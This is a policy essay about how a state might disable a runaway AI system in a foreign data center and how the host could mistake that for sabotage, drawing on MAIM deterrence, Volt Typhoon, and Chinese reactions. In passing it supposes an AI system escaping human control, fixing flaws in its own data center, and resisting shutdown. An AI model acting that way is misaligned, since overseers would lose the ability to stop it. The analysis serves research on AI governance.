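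Finally, the acting state could shut down comparable systems at home. A leading AI power would sacrifice a great deal by doing this, and a saboteur who wants to get ahead has little wish to do it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), Delaney expects that if China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. Delaney adds that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself if the United States slowed down too.

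A state's pause in its own AI development means less if it has little AI to pause. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete, and Russia would lose very little by pausing. Even a leading power could announce a pause and continue in secret. The host would need a way to inspect foreign data centers to find out, and is unlikely to arrange one during the first night.

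### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much signs like these should change a host's opinion. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the host has established that someone caused the outage deliberately, and it sees a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that this was an emergency shutdown rather than sabotage. For each new sign, the host estimates how many times more likely that sign is after an emergency shutdown than after sabotage, then multiplies the odds by that number.

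The acting state has given notice. If notice is 4 times as likely in an emergency shutdown as in sabotage, the odds of an emergency rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. Engineers then report that only one hall is down and that the ministries' servers beside it still work. If such narrow targeting is 3 times as likely in an emergency, the odds rise to 12:9 and the probability to 57%. The host now thinks an emergency shutdown is the more likely explanation, but still sees a 43% chance that a rival has sabotaged it.

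Multiplying the two numbers assumes that, for a given motive, giving notice and aiming narrowly are independent. Saboteurs who give notice must be no more likely to aim narrowly than saboteurs who don't, and the same must hold for states with a genuine emergency. This assumption is doubtful, because a saboteur who sends a false notice will probably choose targets that fit the story. If every saboteur who gave notice aimed as narrowly as an honest state would, the narrow targeting would add no evidence, and the host should keep its estimate at 31%.

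If all saboteurs copied both signs as reliably as honest states show them, the signs would provide no evidence and the host's estimate would return to 10%. Much less copying would still seriously weaken the evidence. Suppose one saboteur in four copies both signs and the other three behave as in the original example. The pair of signs is then only 1 ÷ (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/12) = 3.2 times likelier in an emergency than in sabotage, down from 12 times. This gives a 26% probability of an emergency, lower than the host's estimate after notice alone when no saboteurs were copying.

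| What the host assumes (invented numbers) | Odds, emergency to sabotage | Probability of emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No signs yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Notice | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Notice and narrow targeting, independent | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Both signs, one saboteur in four copies them | 3.2 to 9 | 26% |
| Both signs, every saboteur copies them | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Both signs, no copying, but starting odds of 1 to 19 | 12 to 19 | 39% |

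An acting state would therefore do better to choose signals that are hard to fake than to send many that are easy to fake. It has less influence over the starting odds. A host whose advisers have warned for years that rivals will sabotage its AI might start at odds of 1 to 19 (5%), and the same two signs, even with no copying, would raise that to only 39%.

### The critics and the reply

Critics of MAIM give several reasons to expect a host to be suspicious. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that nobody would know when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to attack. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other almost obsessively and could easily misread what it saw.

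Sabotage might also become routine. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. The sample is small, and players risk nothing, but a government whose projects had been sabotaged for a few years would probably mistake a real emergency shutdown for more sabotage.

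An acting state can also be sincerely mistaken. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing program. Chips and buildings are easiest to count from abroad, but they may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Spies can miss a breakthrough like this, and they can also report a loss of control that has not happened. The host would know that its system had been working normally, so it would think the acting state was lying.

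Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack as it nears superintelligence and so wants to attack first. A host that mistook a shutdown for the start of a sabotage campaign would also want to strike first, for the same reason. It might disable the acting state's data centers while it still could, even though the acting state thought it was dealing with a single rogue system.

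Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM can be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously calls for an attack. They also observe that states regard training an AI model as normal but launching missiles at a data center as unacceptable. They argue that the attacker might even risk a nuclear response, though they rely on the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which a vaguer review replaced in 2022.

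MIRI objects that the proposal's call for transparency is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat until it has inspected. A state seeking to disable a foreign data center in an emergency would face the same problem. It could best prove that the AI system was out of control by entering the building, but the host would have no reason to let it in without that proof.

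Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in September 2025 that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push rivals toward early attacks whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least bring some order to this. They named recursion as one red line and expected it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argued that deterrence does not need exact red lines, since nobody knows how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested that threshold.

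The AI race itself creates much of the suspicion, and a host would think of sabotage even if nobody had written about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Agreed red lines might help a state that disables a data center abroad. If rivals had listed loss of control over an AI as a red line, the host could at least recognize the shutdown as a response it had been told to expect. However, the rivals would have to agree before the emergency, and their agreement would not help a third-country host that had taken no part in the talks.

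But one part of the reply makes an emergency shutdown harder to explain. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication has failed, early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed". A small attack then warns of larger ones. A state that disables only one hall in an emergency wants the host to understand that the damage will stop there, but a host that has studied the escalation ladder could see the same restraint as the first step toward larger attacks. If saboteurs also start small, narrow targeting is no longer 3 times as likely in an emergency as in sabotage, and the host's estimate in the worked example might stay near 31%.

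Delaney, writing after the reply, also expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage if it acts at all. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. A host worried about sabotage should use only the first two estimates, which give 42%, because the sabotage would have happened whether or not the United States backed down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they are high enough to make suspicion reasonable. Delaney also warns that the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power.

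In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr has since proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States would hide, disperse and duplicate parts of its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race. Dispersal would make it harder to limit the scope of an emergency shutdown, because the AI system could be running in many places. The promise would give sabotage greater political consequences, so a host might start with less suspicion. But an emergency shutdown would also break the promise unless the two governments had written in an exception for loss of control, which any saboteur would claim.

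## Chinese reactions to talk of disabling China's AI hardware, 2025 and 2026

American proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) usually treat China as the rival whose data centers someone might sabotage. Chinese officials and commentators reacted publicly in 2025 to the idea that an American company could switch off its chips remotely, and again in 2026 to the idea of bombing data centers. Nobody in either case had disabled anything or claimed that a Chinese AI system was out of control.

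### The H20 and the alleged remote shutdown

The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with performance limited to meet US export rules. The US government stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 and announced in July that it would allow them again. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip, or hidden ways to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

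Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported AI chips verify their location, so that officials could catch smugglers. Representative Bill Foster wanted to go further and told Reuters that month that unlicensed chips should be blocked from starting.

These two functions are quite different technically. In a common design for location checks, a chip answers a signed message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. These messages alone can't switch off a chip. But if the chip needs a valid license to start, whoever controls the licenses may be able to keep it from restarting. A Chinese official who had read about both proposals could reasonably worry that the first would lead to the second.

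Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and that no secret backdoor could be a good one. Nevertheless, on August 10 a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe. Reuters then reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were not in the chips, but the report would not have made Nvidia's denial more persuasive.

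Beijing responded by discouraging purchases of American AI chips. Bloomberg reported in August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. In November Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. When Washington later approved the more powerful H200 for sale, Beijing again told its companies not to buy, according to the podcast AI, Honestly (2026). The podcast attributes this to worries about dependence on American chips and about a US requirement to route the H200s through American territory before delivery. Buyers who fear hidden devices have reason to object to that route.

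Beijing probably had other motives besides fear of a remote shutdown. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips even if they were safe. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how much Chinese officials feared a shutdown, though it is better evidence that they would find such a fear easy to explain to the public.

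A switch inside the chips would appeal to an acting state because it could stop one cluster without affecting the building's power or the other tenants. But the H20 dispute suggests that China would remove any chips it suspected of having one. If a Chinese data center full of Nvidia chips failed for no clear reason, investigators would already suspect a switch in the chips.

### What Stokes recommended and what he discussed

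On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. AGI generally means AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and describes the analysis as informed speculation.

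One of the paper's nine recommendations is for American policymakers to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Another is to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI, and none is for the United States to bomb anything.

But the body of the report does discuss bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on how a trailing state might sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that this would cross a threshold the two countries never have. The options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war.

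At an online event on September 3, Stokes added that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned the science of nuclear weapons and used it to develop policy.

The report lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries, but the exercise is about a China that is about to win. Stokes has also argued for talks on preventing accidents. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, includes an article in which he and Daniel Remler urged President Trump to discuss military AI with President Xi.

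### How the proposal changed as it spread

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the report and the event together, and much of the later coverage drew on its article. By the morning of September 4 in China, the nationalist news site Guancha (2026) had reported in a headline that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centers. The article itself was more careful. It described the strikes as one of several options and conceded that a think tank's report is not a decision of the US government, but argued that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It mentioned neither loss of control nor the recommendation to open diplomatic channels with China.

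A day later, Kankan News (2026), an outlet of Shanghai's state broadcaster, ran a version that had lost more detail. Guancha had correctly reported that American agencies should assess what intelligence would justify a strike. Kankan wrote that they should assess what intelligence they needed to carry one out, which sounds like target selection rather than a decision about whether to strike. Kankan also presented the remark about nuclear policymakers as a comparison Stokes had drawn with preventive strikes.

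Kankan then asked Peng Jiahao, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, to comment. Peng objected that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon to be contained, when it would be the foundation of almost all future technology, as the internet is now. Peng argued that nobody would call the internet a weapon. If Chinese officials also think of advanced AI mainly as the basis of the future economy, they will tend to see the disabling of a large AI data center, even in an emergency, as an attack on China's development.

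Coverage outside China also simplified. Wilkins, writing for the American site Futurism, presented Stokes's remark at the event and his sentence about bombing as one passage. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, has nearly the same headline as Guancha's.

Coverage in Taiwan varied. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) reported the proposed exercise, the diplomatic channels and the risk of loss of control. The broadcaster SET's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* said the strikes were meant to prevent the technology from getting out of control, whereas Stokes had proposed considering them to stop China from getting AGI first. At least one newsroom had therefore confused an attack on a rival with an emergency shutdown, even in peacetime and with the original report freely available.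 A state that carried out an attack would risk having its explanation misreported in the same way within hours.

### Hu Xijin's threat and Hartung's warning

The fiercest reply came late on September 4 from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party. Hu (2026) argued that China should treat a military strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. He wrote that China should choose its first targets from American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific. If the United States had struck data centers on Chinese soil, he argued, China should hit targets in the American homeland at the same time. He suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which he said would cost no more than a few hundred million yuan.

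Both parts of this plan would create new problems of perception. Most American data centers in the Asia-Pacific are in other countries, whose governments would come under attack over a dispute about a Chinese AI system. The United States could not be sure that an incoming intercontinental missile carried a conventional warhead until it landed, so Washington would be the one guessing whether a limited attack was the start of a nuclear war.

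Hu presented the threat as deterrence. He argued that a firmer attitude and better preparations on China's part would make war less likely. He also used the report on data centers as a new argument for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, which he had called for many times before.

Hu wrote as a retired journalist and private citizen, and noted that officials on both sides avoid discussing such showdowns in public. He is not simply a government mouthpiece, and in 2024 he fell silent on social media for about three months after a post about economic policy apparently displeased the authorities. The censors presumably found his threat acceptable, since they left it online, but that does not commit the government to anything. Hu also risked nothing by making the threat, whereas a leader who carried it out would be risking Chinese cities.

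His threat is also narrower than the headlines about it. It covers military strikes, and he did not say what China should do about a cyberattack, a power cut or a supplier who withdraws service. Chinese commentators were not asked about those cases, and their anger at bombing is weak evidence of how they would react to them.

Hu and Guancha both quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who also opposed the strikes. Hartung warned that the strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and he called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future. The warning about war applies equally to an emergency shutdown by bombing. The objection about future use applies less, because the acting state would be responding to something the AI system was already doing. The acting state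 would still have to convince a host of that after the host had just heard Americans discuss preventive strikes.

### What Beijing left unsaid

China's Foreign Ministry does not appear to have replied to the talk of strikes, although its spokespeople answered questions about AI twice in the following days. On September 9 Mao Ning rejected American claims that Chinese companies had copied American AI. On September 14 Guo Jiakun, asked about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat, argued that spreading such a story served nobody's interest. Neither answer contained a threat of retaliation.

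*Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, reported that Chinese state media had equated armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism, but it named no outlet. Neither Guancha nor Kankan made that comparison.

The ministry had ordinary reasons for restraint. The two governments were preparing for a summit in Washington later that month, after which the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. A public threat over a think tank's report would have made the preparations harder and given the report more importance than it had. The ministry's silence therefore does not mean that Beijing would tolerate a strike, and it does not support the view that Beijing has adopted Hu's policy.

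### The Qiushi essay

Better evidence that the Chinese leadership takes loss of control seriously came in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

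Qiushi carries far more weight than Hu's article because the party uses it to explain its thinking to its own officials. If an American president called Beijing to say that an AI system in a Chinese data center was out of control, the officials around the Chinese leader would at least have encountered the idea in their own party's journal, so they would be less likely to dismiss it as an American invention.

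Chinese officials who accept that AI can escape human control could still dismiss a rival's claim that a Chinese system has done so. The claim would be much harder to accept than the general risk, especially if the rival knew more about the system than Beijing did and had just disabled it. The essay is also about global governance, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission for one country to act inside another. An official who fully shared the fears it describes might conclude that China should shut down its own dangerous systems and keep foreigners away from the controls.

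As in the earlier worked example, Chinese officials would be comparing two explanations for disabled hardware, an emergency shutdown and sabotage. The Qiushi essay makes emergencies seem more likely to them, while talk of preventive strikes makes sabotage seem more likely. If both came to seem twice as likely as before, the odds between them would not change. Warnings about runaway AI can therefore make Beijing readier to believe in a real emergency only if they raise the perceived likelihood of an emergency by a larger factor than other evidence raises that of sabotage.

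## Volt Typhoon: how hidden access is read as preparation for attack

American officials have published far more evidence of Chinese access to their infrastructure than Beijing has published of a remote switch in Nvidia's H20 chip. Since 2023 they have warned that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, are hiding in networks that serve American power, water, transport and communications. The group is not publicly known to have switched anything off, but American agencies concluded that it was preparing to. A host state could reach the same conclusion if it found that another state had hidden access to one of its data centers, even if that state kept the access in case an AI there became dangerous.

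### What the agencies found

The first public warnings about Volt Typhoon came on May 24, 2023, from Microsoft and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the hackers had been breaking into organizations on Guam and the American mainland since mid-2021. Guam has American air and naval bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft had only "medium confidence" that the group wanted the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

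By February 2024 the US government was more confident. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, expressed "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was prepositioning. Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years.

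The Volt Typhoon hackers usually got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network, then stole an administrator's password. They used the tools that come with Windows and avoided installing malware, which left little for security software to catch. At some organizations they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. After that they did very little except come back at intervals to steal the passwords again. In one case they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

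### Why the agencies ruled out ordinary spying

The agencies read the access as preparation for attack partly because some of the targets, such as small water utilities, held few secrets worth spying for. SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China* mentions one such victim, the power and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers had access for nearly a year. The intruders' behavior also pointed to attack. They took passwords and studied how the networks were laid out, but the agencies did not see them copying the documents a spy would want. They also moved toward the computers that control physical equipment, and in one confirmed case they had reached one control system and could have reached a second.

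CISA said this access would allow damage such as tampering with the heating and air conditioning of server rooms, which is also one of the simplest ways to shut down a data center.

Later evidence makes it harder to separate spying from preparing an attack. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, published the results of three years of tracking the group. Its lead researcher, Mike Horka, told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that the hackers had also taken documents about military operations, and that he thought their purpose was "a combination of the two". The agencies' high confidence about disruption can still be justified, since the same access can serve both purposes. But the agencies became confident partly because they had observed that the hackers were not behaving like spies, which was not true at every victim.

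### China's denials and the meeting in Geneva

In 2024 the Chinese government attributed Volt Typhoon to a criminal ransomware gang. That December, Chinese officials met members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva and linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The Journal described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek reported that they also concluded the hacking was meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan.

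Experienced officials met the people responsible in person and still had to work out whether they had heard a confession. A state that wanted a host to understand why it had access to a data center would have to explain itself much more plainly.

Beijing still publicly denies the allegations and accuses Washington of keeping hidden access of its own, in nearly the same words Washington uses. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the NSA had attacked China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and had prepositioned the means to disrupt it. He complained that the United States had never responded to the charge.

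### The American response

Around the turn of 2024, the FBI cut Volt Typhoon off from a network of hijacked routers it used to disguise its traffic. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs, which helped the FBI, had already seen the replacement in November 2023. The hackers now link a few hijacked devices into a chain, use it for one break-in, clean up and discard it. They can build a new chain in under two minutes, so "there isn't one network to take down", Horka told Kapko (2026) in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, many of them in Hawaii, California and Texas, states that support American operations in the Pacific. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

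*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concludes that American efforts to deter these intrusions have not changed China's behavior. President Donald Trump is also less certain about the intrusions than his agencies were. After he met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he was asked about Chinese hackers in power grids and water plants. He replied, "Well, you don't know that", then added that it was very possible, according to Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026). The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment named Volt Typhoon in 2025. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* points out that the 2026 edition did not.

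The United States saw Volt Typhoon's alarming intrusion as hostile, but it has publicly responded with warnings, takedowns and diplomacy, and did not use force. A host that discovered that a foreign state had access to its data centers might be just as restrained, as long as everything was still running.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other. One buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbor sees the weapons but not the motive, so it buys weapons too, and both end up less secure. Jervis thought this problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones, and worst when both are true.

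Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that computer networks come close to that worst case, partly because getting into a well-defended network, learning how it works and preparing a tool for it can take months or years. A government that waits for a crisis will be too late, so governments break in beforehand, perhaps into many networks they will never need.

A state can use the same access to steal secrets, to prepare an attack, or to defend itself by watching foreign hackers choose their next targets. The NSA has done this to Chinese hackers, breaking into their computers and using what it learned to protect American networks.

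But as Acton also warned, defenders cannot quickly tell what an intruder's code is for or be sure they have found all of it. A cautious government assumes the worst and breaks into the intruder's networks in turn, and the intruder's government may discover this and reason the same way. States have eased the older dilemma by letting inspectors count each other's missiles, but a hidden foothold is hard to show to an inspector because the other side will close it as soon as it knows where to look.

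Volt Typhoon may not be a pure example of Jervis's security dilemma. That dilemma is tragic because each side misjudges the other, but the American agencies may be right that China is preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. Even so, Beijing could regard the preparation as defensive, a way to keep the United States out of what China considers its own affairs.

### Standing access for an emergency

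If a government fears that it will one day have to stop an AI system abroad within hours, it may decide that it needs standing access to the data centers where such systems run. Its hackers would then have to behave much as Volt Typhoon did.

| What the American agencies saw | What they inferred | Why access for an AI emergency would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Years of access with almost no activity | The intruders were waiting for a crisis | The emergency may never come |
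| Repeated theft of passwords | They wanted the access to keep working | A shutdown at short notice needs current passwords |
| Little interest in documents | This was not ordinary spying | The acting state wants to stop the machines, and may not care what else is on them |
| Movement toward control systems | They meant to disrupt physical equipment | Cooling and power controls can stop a whole hall |

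Each sign is about as likely to come from an honest planner as from a saboteur, so by the reasoning of the earlier worked example, none should change the host's estimate much. Restraint can even count against the acting state. If its hackers left the customers' data alone, the host could not explain the intrusion as spying, which is the most innocent explanation available because governments are used to it.

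The host would also be largely right to see the access as preparation for attack, since its purpose would be to disable the data center. An honest planner and a saboteur differ in the circumstances in which they would use the access, and those circumstances are recorded, if anywhere, in the acting state's classified plans.

The way an acting state gains access could make that access look more like preparation for attack. Volt Typhoon has targeted companies that manage computers for others, presumably because breaking into one gives access to many customers. An acting state that wanted to reach dozens of data centers could save time in the same way, but investigators would then find that it had access to every hospital, bank and ministry the company served. If some of those networks were entangled with military ones, the investigators would have to report that too.

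In *Cyber Redlines and China* (2026), Elizabeth Vish urged Trump to use his May meeting with Xi to start getting Chinese hackers out of American infrastructure. Any rule against such access would presumably apply to both countries. Washington would then have to give up standing access to Chinese data centers or ask for an exception, and Beijing would learn from the request what to look for.

### Do cyber operations escalate?

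A substantial body of research suggests that fears of cyber escalation are exaggerated. Erica Lonergan (then Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan gave several reasons in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A victim that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may lack the access it needs at the time. Even with access, the effects are uncertain and usually limited, and using a capability may mean losing it. The victim is also unlikely to respond with military force, because cyberattacks have rarely done enough harm to justify it. The Lonergans developed the argument in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), adding that secrecy lets both sides avoid a public confrontation.

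In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. Cyber operations can also take the place of a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off an air strike, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian computers instead.

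The record is mostly espionage, stolen or erased data, websites flooded with traffic, and political interference, but it includes a few shutdowns. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, during a conflict in which Russia was already using far more violent means. According to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026), at least 12 American states reported attacks on water utilities' controllers in July 2026, and some systems lost pressure. The next month, The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days.

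These cases show that states can absorb a short shutdown of something important. But no attacker in these cases announced itself, explained why the victim's machines had to stay off, and tried to keep them off. A state carrying out an emergency shutdown would have to do all three, and so would lose the secrecy and limited harm that have kept cyber operations from escalating. The lack of ready access still helps, because a host that cannot quickly retaliate against the acting state's computers has time to hear the explanation, but that host might also turn to other weapons sooner. The Lonergans' fourth reason, that victims rarely suffer enough to consider responding with bombs, is no protection if hospitals and ministries lose their systems for a week.

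These findings are therefore more reassuring about the discovery of hidden access than about its use. A state caught with such access in peacetime can expect anger and takedowns, but there is little evidence of what would follow if it used that access against a major data center.

### Has AI made early access unnecessary?

Buchanan's argument depends on break-ins being slow. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the newest AI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and the models started with some extra access. If real data centers were as easy to take over, a state could wait until an emergency to break in, leaving no hidden access for the host to find in peacetime.

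But a real data center has defenders, who also have AI. Ferren and colleagues write that the new tools exploit flaws faster than people can repair them, but can also harden software at scale. If the runaway system is a good hacker, it may be fixing security flaws in its own data center. Besides breaking in, the acting state has to learn which hall the system occupies and what else would stop if it were shut down. Hackers in a hurry are more likely to switch off the wrong thing.

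Repairs can also cause confusion about why systems fail. In November 2026, a series of outages hit American banks, airlines and the NSA's internal classified network. Bank executives and NSA sources told Congress that the cause was hurried updates to fix flaws that AI had found, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. The homeland security secretary was "98 percent" certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. After such a month, a host would be more likely to mistake a foreign shutdown for another botched update, at least until the state responsible announced itself.

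If an acting state has hidden access, constant repairs force its hackers to return more often to maintain it, and each visit risks detection. The state might therefore replace some standing access with quick break-ins. This would not restore the host's trust, because a host that searched its networks and found nobody could no longer conclude that it would be safe the next week.

### Access the host knows about

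The acting state could instead tell the host about its access. If it gave details, the host could close the access the same day. A vague announcement would achieve nothing. Trump told Xi in May 2026, by his own account, that "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", which can only have sent Chinese investigators looking. Declared access makes sense only if the host agrees to it. For example, the host could give a foreign government a command that stops one AI cluster, which the host's own engineers could log and test. Few governments would agree to this for a site that also served their ministries, and those with an advanced AI industry might refuse it at any site.

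A host state would more easily accept a switch that it controls. The host would build the means to stop an AI cluster quickly, and a foreign government that saw danger would call and ask the host to use it. No foreigner would enter the network, the host's engineers could avoid disrupting neighboring tenants, and nobody would mistake the shutdown for the start of a war. The switch would need protection against hackers, a risk Nvidia has raised about kill switches in chips. It would also have to work even if the AI system tried to prevent the shutdown. Foreign observers could attend regular tests, much as inspectors watch other equipment that states have promised to maintain.

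This would suit a third-country host best, because it may have no stake in the AI system and strong reasons to keep its other customers online. It would be much less useful if the host owns the system and thinks nothing is wrong. The foreign government's intelligence services would then be tempted to keep hidden access as a backup. If the host found that access, it would probably stop inviting observers and might not answer the next call.

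## Stuxnet, the 2007 strike in Syria, and the pressure to retaliate

Volt Typhoon's hackers are not publicly known to have used their access to break anything, but attackers in two earlier cases did destroy equipment that a foreign government valued. Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor in September 2007, and the Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, broke Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010. Neither Syria nor Iran went to war in response. The attackers kept quiet and the victims understated their losses, which made it easier for the victims not to respond. A state that disables a dangerous AI system abroad could copy only part of this approach, because many people would notice the outage and the host needs to learn why it happened.

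### The strike on Al Kibar

In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, broke into a house in Vienna and copied files from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief. The files included about three dozen photographs taken inside a large building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) drew on conversations with about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct what followed. The photographs showed a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean design. The Mossad thought its only possible purpose was to make plutonium for a bomb.

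Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked the United States to bomb the Syrian site. American analysts agreed that it was a reactor, but they could not find the rest of a weapons program and had only "low confidence" that Syria had one. President George W. Bush instead proposed an ultimatum, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council supervising the reactor's removal. Olmert feared that Syria would stall until the reactor was running, and that bombing it then could contaminate the Euphrates. A warning would also have given Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, time to protect the site with air defenses or, as one American official put it, a kindergarten. Officials planning an emergency shutdown of foreign data centers would hear the same argument against giving notice.

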